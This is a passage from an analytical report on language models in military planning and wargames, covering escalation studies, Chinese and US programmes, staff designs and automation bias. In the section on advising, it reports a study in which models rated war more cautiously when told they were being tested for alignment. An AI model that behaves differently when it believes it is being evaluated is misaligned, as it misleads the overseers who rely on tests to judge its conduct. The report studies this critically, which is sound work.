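The agents' choices are assumptions too, and harder to vary. If the enemy agent attacks the north bridge in every run, more runs won't show that sending the reserve north leaves the south open. Developers can script a second enemy that turns south. But when a language model plays the enemy, its choices also reflect tendencies from its training that the staff never entered and may not know about. Researchers have been measuring those tendencies since 2024, mostly by putting models in charge of countries in invented crises.

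### The first crisis games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later work. The researchers had one model at a time play all eight countries in a simulation lasting 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, from negotiations to nuclear attack, and a language model described the consequences. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated at first, and most occasionally made a violent or nuclear move that nobody could have predicted from earlier moves. Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models in 2025, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

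*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts. The experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and the models then simulated those teams. Humans and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a dialogue among the players or only for the team's decision. The simulations also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences, a serious weakness in a tool meant to imitate a particular enemy commander.

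In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Its average escalation score over ten games was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, cut the score to 3.33. Adding a short instruction to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear moves.

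Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything it wanted could still have scored well. And if fewer than fifty words can more than halve escalation, other words might increase it without the officer who typed them realising.

### Civilian targets in simulated air wars

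Drinkall adapted Rivera's design to measure what the models chose to bomb. In each game, six unnamed countries, all run by the same model, fought an air war for 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, half of which were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 played 30 games each, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

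To estimate the harm, Drinkall assigned every strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks on similar targets. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a residential city as 221.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with at least one strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
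| Civilian targets struck per game | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use sites struck per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Six countries with three actions a turn can take 252 actions in a game. Random choices from the list would include about 42 attacks on civilian targets, so all three models largely avoided such attacks compared with chance. But the law of armed conflict forbids them, and an officer reviewing LLaMA's choices would have had to find three or four such attacks among about 250 actions.

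The gap between LLaMA and Gemini in civilian strikes is statistically significant, but the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. The region rarely made a significant difference. Among the exceptions, Gemini struck dual-use sites 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and LLaMA struck them 1.5 times as often in Eastern Europe. With only ten games per model in each region, the study could have missed a moderate regional bias.

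Drinkall acknowledges that listing so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. No competent staff would offer a commander a refugee camp as a target, and the casualty figures ignore warnings, population density and the time of day, so they are useful only for comparing models. The rise over the course of a game is more relevant to headquarters because planning agents also revise their work over many rounds. A test that stops after the first round would miss such a rise.

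### Frontier models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) matched three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals, a threat to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike.

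Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the numbers Payne used for scoring.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
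|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it went as high as a tactical nuclear strike | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it went as high as a nuclear threat against cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached full nuclear war | none | 2, both through simulated accidents | 1, by choice |
| Wins in games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

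In 95% of the games, at least one side escalated as far as a tactical nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the escalation ladder. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. Its most escalatory action was typically moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline, and something beyond a nuclear threat against cities in games with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game, Gemini's assessment would have given a commander the correct warning that GPT-5.2's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but also the incorrect forecast that GPT-5.2 would only make another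 threat.

Many of these results follow from the rules. A side won by gaining territory, and each turn the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. The victory conditions did not include deaths. A model that made concessions would have been playing badly, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence of what a model would advise a government to do.

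The prompts also pushed towards action. Both sides in the first-strike scenario were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, which Payne acknowledges makes it impossible to isolate the effect of time pressure completely. No human teams played the same games for comparison.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the game's simulated accidents. Once a model had reached the nuclear part of the ladder, each action carried a 5% to 15% risk that the game would replace it with one up to three steps higher, never with a lower one. This happened 46 times in the 21 games and caused two of the three full nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. The post also objects that some of Payne's totals mix these accidents with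 the models' own choices.

### From deciding to advising

In a headquarters, a model would recommend an action to someone else. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this situation. Its researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend one of several fixed options to a named country. The 151 scenarios covered escalation, arms control, and the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to prevent it. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences to turn these scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

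In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common, and the share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's because the scenarios and models differ, but the contrast fits the suspicion that Payne's scoring rules produced much of the escalation.

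When asked the same question five times, the models often changed their advice. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The researchers had set the temperature to 1, which allows considerable randomness, and shuffled the options each time. The answers were still far from random, since a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row in only about 44% of cases. But an officer who asks only once cannot tell how consistently the model would give the same answer.

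Consistent models can also give bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' advice depended on which country they were advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and about 10% of those to the United States. Some of this difference may be sound, because the countries have different doctrines. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three models, by up to 8 percentage points.

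Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers. Their multiple-choice format also left out much of what an adviser would suggest, such as asking for more information or consulting allies. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all the subjects, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

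Tests may also make models look more cautious than they are in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 versions of the question varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7. When Chupilkin added a sentence to tell the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings.

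The sentence also made civilian deaths the largest factor in the ratings for 12 models, mainly because the chance of success, previously the largest factor for 17, now counted for less. The models were again playing a national leader, and the mention of human values hinted at the answer the tester wanted. Even so, an army that tells the system it is running a safety test may see milder recommendations than its officers later receive.

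The findings on consistency, wording and differences between models apply best to staff work, because they concern how a model answers a question, regardless of who makes the decision. A staff can allow for them by asking the same question several times, with and without the deadline, and by asking a second model. If the recommendation changes, officers need to settle the question themselves. The rates of nuclear use and of strikes on hospitals apply poorly, because they depend on menus and scoring rules that no headquarters would use and on models that their developers have since replaced.

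Those tendencies matter more when a model plays the enemy. Suppose the staff at the river test a show of force meant to turn the column back. If the enemy agent backs down as rarely as Payne's models did, the plan will fail in most runs, and the staff may replace it with a more violent one. The danger predates language models. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, cites a 2021 study that found heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

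### Virtual commanders in China

Chinese military researchers have built software to act as the commander in such simulations. Jia, Ming and Ge (2025), in *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, explain that existing simulations of joint operations have no capable built-in decision-maker, which makes it hard to test plans without human participants. Their "virtual commander" is meant to imitate how a human commander thinks and acts in a campaign. The abstract describes a framework and several models but gives no test results.

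*Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, Chen's report for the South China Morning Post, describes a project led by Jia at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College. The software holds supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It copies human commanders' experience and personality, including their flaws. The researchers confine it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces and only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission can mobilise them. According to War on the Rocks, the PLA's official newspaper also says that in decision support, machines may draft options but final authority and responsibility stay with the human commander.

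War Skull, an older PLA wargaming system whose second version dates from 2020, can switch strategies to suit different opponents. Defense One (2025) notes that its value for real combat remains uncertain, partly because complex situations produce unpredictable behaviour.

One Chinese system may already be in military use. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that the PLA has deployed an agent that supports battalion-level decisions. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, citing the South China Morning Post, adds that in simulated amphibious assaults the agent made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders and identified relevant information with more than 90% accuracy, though neither figure measures the quality of its decisions.

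There is also reason to wait for a second source on the deployment. The claim comes from a paper in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*. In January 2024, the South China Morning Post published a story, based on another paper from that journal, that linked a military laboratory to the technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares then fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputes that the paper showed this link.

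Secrecy also creates a risk. Nouwens argues in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, escalation will become more likely because of a lack of understanding of how its decisions are made and what data they are based on.

### The US Air Force's wargames

The US Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its wargames. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which agents represent "every entity" in a game and respond to events in real time. The agents would play against one another, against people or alongside people. On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said that the tools the Air Force uses to explore its own courses of action work equally well for the enemy's (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

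Niewood also said that the Air Force does not really know how to simulate the confusion and missing information of real fighting (the fog of war), even for its own side. A simulation that leaves these out will favour plans that depend on every unit knowing where the others are. Niewood suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help.

*Human vs. Machine* gives some reason to doubt such personas, because the models it tested could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds, though those models date from 2023 and 2024. Developers could test an American persona by having the officer it imitates play the same game. A Chinese persona would be much harder to check, because China has fought no major regional war in recent years that American analysts could observe.

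## Dividing staff work between officers and agents

A brigade that uses software agents to search reports, draft plans and wargame them needs its officers to manage those agents. The officers assign tasks, check the results, settle conflicts between agents and keep working when the network fails. An executive officer or chief of staff already does much of this for a human staff, but human officers usually ask when an instruction is unclear.

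### Running a staff of agents

If the operations officer asks whether the reserve can reach the north bridge by 4 a.m., a logistics captain would probably ask whether to assume wet roads. An agent may pick an assumption without asking, so the officer has to specify what to assume, which sources to use, the deadline and who will check the answer.

The officer also needs to know which tasks each agent does well, and general impressions are a poor guide. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites tests in which the model Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in six attempts out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols, who runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, argues that armed forces should qualify agents task by task, and that commanders must take responsibility for every risk because giving an agent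 an order does not make it answerable.

Agents' outputs can contradict one another. A logistics agent might give a march time for a dry road while an intelligence agent reports rain. If another agent merges the two reports, it may keep the march time and mention the rain two paragraphs later. Instructing the merging agent to list contradictions would bring the problem to the executive officer's attention.

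If the connection to the server fails, the officers need a recent copy of the plan and a map they can update by hand. They also need enough people who understand the reasons behind the plan, since they will have to change it.

### Three designs from CSIS

*Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a 2025 CSIS report by Jensen and Strohmeyer, proposes three replacements for the numbered staff sections. Benjamin Jensen also wrote the American University article on shrinking headquarters.

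A networked staff keeps the sections but cuts each to a few specialists and an agent. At the river, the intelligence agent would work out how the enemy might cross. The artillery agent would use that result to choose areas to shell and check them against the ammunition in stock. Specialists review the agents' conclusions before they reach the commander.

In a relational staff, teams made up only of agents plan in parallel. The commander might tell one team to defend the bank and another to shell the column before it deploys, then choose between the finished plans. This design needs the fewest people, but a commander without enough experience will struggle to ask the agents the right questions.

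In an adaptive staff, a small group of officers guides a planning agent, and other agents continually adjust its plans as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change. An adaptive staff needs more people than a relational staff but fewer than a networked one.

| | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns work | Specialists in each section | The commander or a few senior officers | A small staff, through a planning agent |
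| Who checks it | The same specialists | Whoever chooses between the plans | The small staff, as the options change |
| Who reconciles conflicts | Largely the agents, by adjusting to one another | Whoever chooses between the plans | Agents and staff, through repeated revision |
| Main weakness | Broken links between agents | Loss or error of a key officer | No clear point at which to stop revising and act |

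All three designs need officers who can take over when the network degrades. The networked staff keeps the most specialists who could do this. In the relational staff, the few officers who choose between plans would be obvious targets, and Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China to go after them with blackmail and assassination as well as jamming.

No headquarters tried any of the designs. The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history and military doctrine into Donovan, a Scale AI platform. They then had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini describe each design, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns. Three workshops of about ten experienced officers each discussed the answers. The models also gave each design 90 scores, which averaged as follows:

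| Chinese campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | **4.07** |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | **4.40** |
| Landing | 3.30 | **4.60** | 4.23 |
| Published overall average | 3.59 | 3.90 | **4.39** |

The report's key findings state that the adaptive staff scored highest in every scenario, but the relational staff scored highest in the landing scenario. The adaptive staff's three scenario scores also average 4.23 rather than 4.39, which would cut its overall lead from 0.49 to 0.33.

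The differences between the designs are statistically significant, but this shows only that three chatbots rated three written descriptions fairly consistently. The chatbots had also supplied many of the strengths and weaknesses they were rating. They did not score a conventional staff, so the scores do not support the report's finding that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than larger ones.

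Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative. They mainly recommend several years of experiments in which rival staff designs face the same scenarios, with annual reports to Congress. They also want servers that work when cut off, records of how agents reached each recommendation, and a study of how much computing power such staffs need. Officers would need to learn to analyze data and manage agents. They compare fielding agents without such training to the naval defeat off Savo Island in 1942, when American sailors did not understand their new radars.

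The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid for *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, according to CSIS's summary page. Matthew Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells agents for military planning.

### Fourteen students against two

An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College compared finished staff work. Fourteen students carried out a mission analysis largely by hand, while two others built agents on Palantir's Vantage platform to do the same job. Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student there, describe the experiment in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

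The pair used four agents. One read all the scenario documents and listed tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks, and another covered only intelligence. A third, acting as executive officer, combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing plans. The fourth turned everything into a briefing without access to the original documents, so it could not notice what the others had missed.

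The fourteen students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, or roughly four person-hours, and spent one of those two hours setting up the agents. A pair with agents ready from an earlier exercise might save that hour. The times are not quite comparable, because the larger team's included half an hour of rehearsal and the account lists none for the pair. The parts of the larger team's time also add up to five and a half hours rather than five.

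Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing 60% equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90% excluding slides that depend on graphics. The agents wrote clearer and more concise problem and mission statements than the students. But the intelligence agent could only describe obstacles and enemy positions in words, and without maps its section scored 30%. Weist and Kepley attribute other missing elements, including risk assessments, to gaps in the agents' instructions.

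A rating of 100% meant an exact match with the human products, so the scale could not show when the agents had done better or whether the students' work was good. The article does not say who graded the products or whether the graders knew which team had written each one. It also covers only one run of one scenario.

Length can also distort such comparisons. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested language models on mission analysis, longer outputs tended to score higher. Imposing a 3,000-word limit reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.70 to 0.26.

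Despite these gaps, the experiment is good evidence that two officers can produce a usable first draft of the written parts in an afternoon, but weak evidence that they can replace fourteen officers.

### Thunderforge and the 36% claim

A more widely advertised figure comes from Thunderforge, the Pentagon project that uses agents to draft and wargame plans. In October 2026 *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, credited Breaking Defense with reporting that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36% faster. Their output was as good as that of control groups or better, according to "independent testing by a leading defense research organization".

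The summary also describes a new Scale AI eBook about Thunderforge. The same figure heads a page on Defense One's website, marked as sponsored by Scale AI, that offers the eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, for download. Neither page names the research organisation, and the original test does not appear to be public. The number of teams, their experience, the tools the control groups used and the people who judged quality are therefore unknown.

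With only a few teams, the estimate of time saved is imprecise. Suppose six teams used agents and six did not, and times within each group typically varied by 30% of the average. A measured saving of 36% would then be compatible with a true saving anywhere from about 2% to 70%.

The advertisement also makes a broader claim than the summary. It promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36%, while the summary refers to mission analysis, one of the seven steps of the MDMP. If mission analysis takes a quarter of the planning time, a 36% saving on that step shortens the whole process by only 9%.

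Scale AI has a direct interest in the result. It announced in *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) that it was the project's prime contractor, and it has since urged NATO to adopt agents that it describes as "already proven in pilot command and control systems" in the United States.

Thunderforge's aims are plausible. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* explains that officers now spend hundreds of hours gathering unit reports, timetables and bridge capacities from incompatible systems. Thunderforge's agents would also criticise plans from the viewpoint of different kinds of forces and point out weaknesses that human planners missed. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reports that US Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage. A one-third saving on mission analysis would be modest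 next to the staff college's result and may well be real, but a command deciding how many planners to keep cannot rely on it yet.

### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people consider it the most efficient in American history. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through these exercises. Soldiers practised finding, checking and prioritising targets and assigning them to firing units, at first in simulations and later with live rounds at practice targets.

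Probasco's study, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is based on interviews with people involved in the project and a visit to one exercise. It gives no figures for speed, accuracy or the number of targets in either case, partly because the system is in operational use, so "performance" could mean targets per hour or something broader.

The conditions also differed. The 2003 cell worked in a war, with civilians near its targets and an enemy who moved and hid, while the corps' cell worked in exercises that its own side had designed. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, since the 2,000 may include people who supported the cell from elsewhere, while the 20 are only those in the cell.

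Much of the labour has also moved out of the headquarters, and a full comparison would count the people who now do it. At least 21 companies worked on the system, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. Engineers sat with the soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles. When the weather changed and a detection algorithm became less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with developers to improve it. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at US Transportation Command during the war with Iran, when technical "embeds" prototyped dozens of apps beside its operators.

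Another estimate puts the saving lower. Joe O'Callaghan, the now-retired colonel who led the corps' work on Maven, said on a podcast that a classified study had found Maven let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff* relays the remark from The Economist. O'Callaghan was describing planning, however, while the estimate of a hundredth was for targeting. Both figures suggest a large saving, which is believable because so much of the old work was moving data by hand, but neither is a sound basis for setting the size of a new headquarters.

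Army leaders hope that firing units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### What a smaller staff gains and loses

Small staffs are easier to hide and move, and they spend less time coordinating. Fourteen people form 91 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while two people form only one pair. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Jensen expects officers to use the time they save on making slides to ask "what if" questions and explore plans under different assumptions.

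Some civilian evidence supports this. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 435 participants to teams with or without ChatGPT. Six independent raters scored each piece of work, a safeguard the staff college's account does not mention. The teams with ChatGPT did better, but they did not have to carry out their plans under fire or keep working when the software failed.

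Checking can use up much of the time saved. The two students at the staff college finished three hours before the larger team, so they could spend six person-hours on checking before losing their lead, less than a tenth of the labour the fourteen had put in. If a proper check took half as much work as doing the analysis by hand, it would need about 35 person-hours, or more than 17 hours for each student. The total labour would still fall by almost half, but the commander would get the analysis much later than from the larger team. The Air Force's planning trials had the same problem, because people still had to check that the software's rapid plans would work.

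Officers can focus on verifying the few facts on which the decision depends and let ordinary code check march times and fuel. Tadross and Jonker (2026) go further in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, written for Scale AI. They argue that commanders who review every piece of data create "a fatal bottleneck" and should supervise the agents' logic instead. This approach requires thorough testing beforehand, and it doesn't help much with omissions.

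A small staff also has less spare capacity. If the network fails and two officers have to repeat the students' 70 person-hours of analysis by hand, each faces 35 hours of work, but the brigade at the river has only four hours before the enemy could attack. If one officer is lost, a two-person team loses half its people, while the larger team loses a fourteenth.

Nichols would have units run models on hardware they control, so they can keep working without a distant server. That helps against jamming but not against a shell hitting the command post. A second cell elsewhere, with its own copy of the plan, would protect against both, but it would add back some of the people the agents were meant to replace.

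A smaller staff also has fewer people who might object. An engineer who has seen a bridge collapse may doubt the forty-tonne figure when nobody else does. Weist and Kepley acknowledge that fluent AI output can hide conflicts between priorities that a human staff would bring out by arguing, but they reply that their agents also exposed assumptions the humans had missed. A staff can assign one agent to criticize the plan, or use models from different companies. But rival teams of agents that share a model may miss the same problems, and a higher temperature setting varies their answers without adding knowledge.

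The effect on junior officers would take longer to appear. At Fort Polk, section chiefs caught wrong unit names and march times because they had written such orders themselves. A captain who has only edited an agent's drafts may not recognise a bad one ten years later as a section chief. Smaller staffs also have fewer junior posts in which to learn. Jensen and Strohmeyer recognise part of the problem. If planning is worth more than the plan, as an old military saying has it, officers who hand the work to agents risk losing what they would learn from doing it.

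Weist and Kepley answer that agents free officers from routine writing so that they can practise framing problems and making judgements. Their experiment could not test this, because it measured one piece of work rather than what the students could do months later. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall, and the doctors were experienced rather than beginners.

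In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of wars fought after 2030, and that armed forces that keep humans in or on the loop will lose. Lacey still concludes that officers will need to understand war as deeply as possible, because the commander's intent will matter more.

Staff colleges could require students to plan by hand before they use agents, and brigades could run some exercises with the agents switched off. In ordinary work, a junior officer could write a short mission analysis before opening the agent's version. The officer would get practice and, by comparing the two, might notice something the agent had left out, though writing it would use up some of the time the agent had saved.

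## How officers use machine recommendations

Suppose a brigade's planning software recommends sending the whole reserve to the north bridge, and the commander must accept or refuse. To check the recommendation, the commander needs time, evidence from outside the software, some knowledge of how often the software gets such questions wrong, and the authority to refuse. Without these, an officer can do little more than reread the recommendation. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) uses the case of a Chinese ship to argue that a human in the loop does not remove the danger.

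### What a check requires

Outside evidence is harder to find than it seems, because several reports can share the same mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and friendly fire wounded two Rangers. The snipers and gunners may have seen the same movement when everyone expected an enemy. No AI was involved, and Ramos thinks software that pointed out contradictions between the sensors might have changed the outcome.

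Officers may also have formal authority to reject a recommendation but good reasons not to use it. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong may look reckless, while one who followed it can say they used the most advanced tool available. War on the Rocks attributes much of this to institutions. If superiors reward speed and apparent certainty, a staff officer who stops to question a recommendation appears only to be causing delay.

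During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace, and its training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but little time or information to judge whether they should. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

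The Patriot can also fire automatically, which goes beyond decision support, but its crews had the same task as an officer reviewing a recommendation. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system had seen every flight once and mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been about friendly aircraft.

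### When most alerts are false

The same arithmetic applies to a detector that searches drone video. Suppose it examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 are military vehicles. It catches 95% of the vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of everything else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other objects | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

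Only 190 of the detector's 680 flags are right, and that share, 28%, is the figure an officer needs. The detector is called "95% accurate" because it flags 95% of military vehicles, but an officer who hears that description might expect 19 flags in 20 to be right.

The flags are still useful. Before the detector ran, any given object had a 2% chance of being a military vehicle. A flag raises this to 28%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1%. A flag is therefore a good reason for a reviewer to look at an object, but not to attack it.

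A second source helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose a radar with the same error rates examines the 680 flagged objects. It confirms about 180 of the vehicles and only about 25 of the other objects, so 88% of the objects flagged by both are vehicles.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common military vehicles are where the detector is used. On a road where half the objects are military vehicles, 95% of its flags would be correct. If an army measures this share on a training range full of tanks and then uses the detector over a town, its reviewers will trust the flags far too much.

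If a human reviewer correctly judges nine in ten of the flagged objects, the reviewer keeps 171 of the real vehicles and lets through 49 of the others. This means 78% of the approved flags are right, up from 28% before review. The improvement depends on the reviewer judging each object independently of the detector. If the reviewer approves whatever the detector flags, the figure stays at 28%.

### Deference, anchoring and refusal

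Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, people act on a wrong recommendation, such as by sending the reserve north on a false report. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as when nobody watches the southern road because the software has not flagged it.

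Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A staff that starts with a plan to defend the north bridge tends to produce variations on that plan, even after finding a problem with it. The first answer can come from a machine or from a confident colonel.

People can also ignore good advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when the advice comes from software that is more reliable than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system in 1988. The Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded an Iranian airliner climbing while operators reported it descending. Training officers only to distrust machines would make such errors more common.

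Wilcox and Metcalf describe a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which anchoring and automation bias appeared together. Officers on a course for theatre army staffs, the headquarters that run Army operations across a whole region, played a scenario set in the Pacific. One team could use Scale AI's Donovan platform, running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, but its members asked the platform for solutions as soon as they were allowed to.

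Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. About thirty minutes into the game, the players realised it would not work. One of them still deferred to it and said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, relying on the plan delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They do not report how a team without AI did, so it is unclear whether a flawed plan from a human planner would have delayed the team just as long. The remark is still significant because the player made it after the team had found the flaw. One member gave the machine's approval more weight than outside evidence, even though the team had enough time to use that evidence.

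Teams may also talk less when a machine has already given an answer. In NASA cockpit experiments described by Modern War Institute, some crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists made the wrong choice more often and discussed it less beforehand. If the same happens in a headquarters, the executive officer will hear less of the debate that would normally expose a mistake.

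War on the Rocks distinguishes automation bias, where the commander can still see the alternatives, from cases where the software discards options before the commander sees them. Training officers to question recommendations helps with automation bias, but someone has to review what the software discarded to find the missing options.

### Experiments with cadets and serving personnel

Horowitz and Kahn ran an early large experiment in 2022, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on its advice too much, and this tendency levelled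 off among the most knowledgeable.

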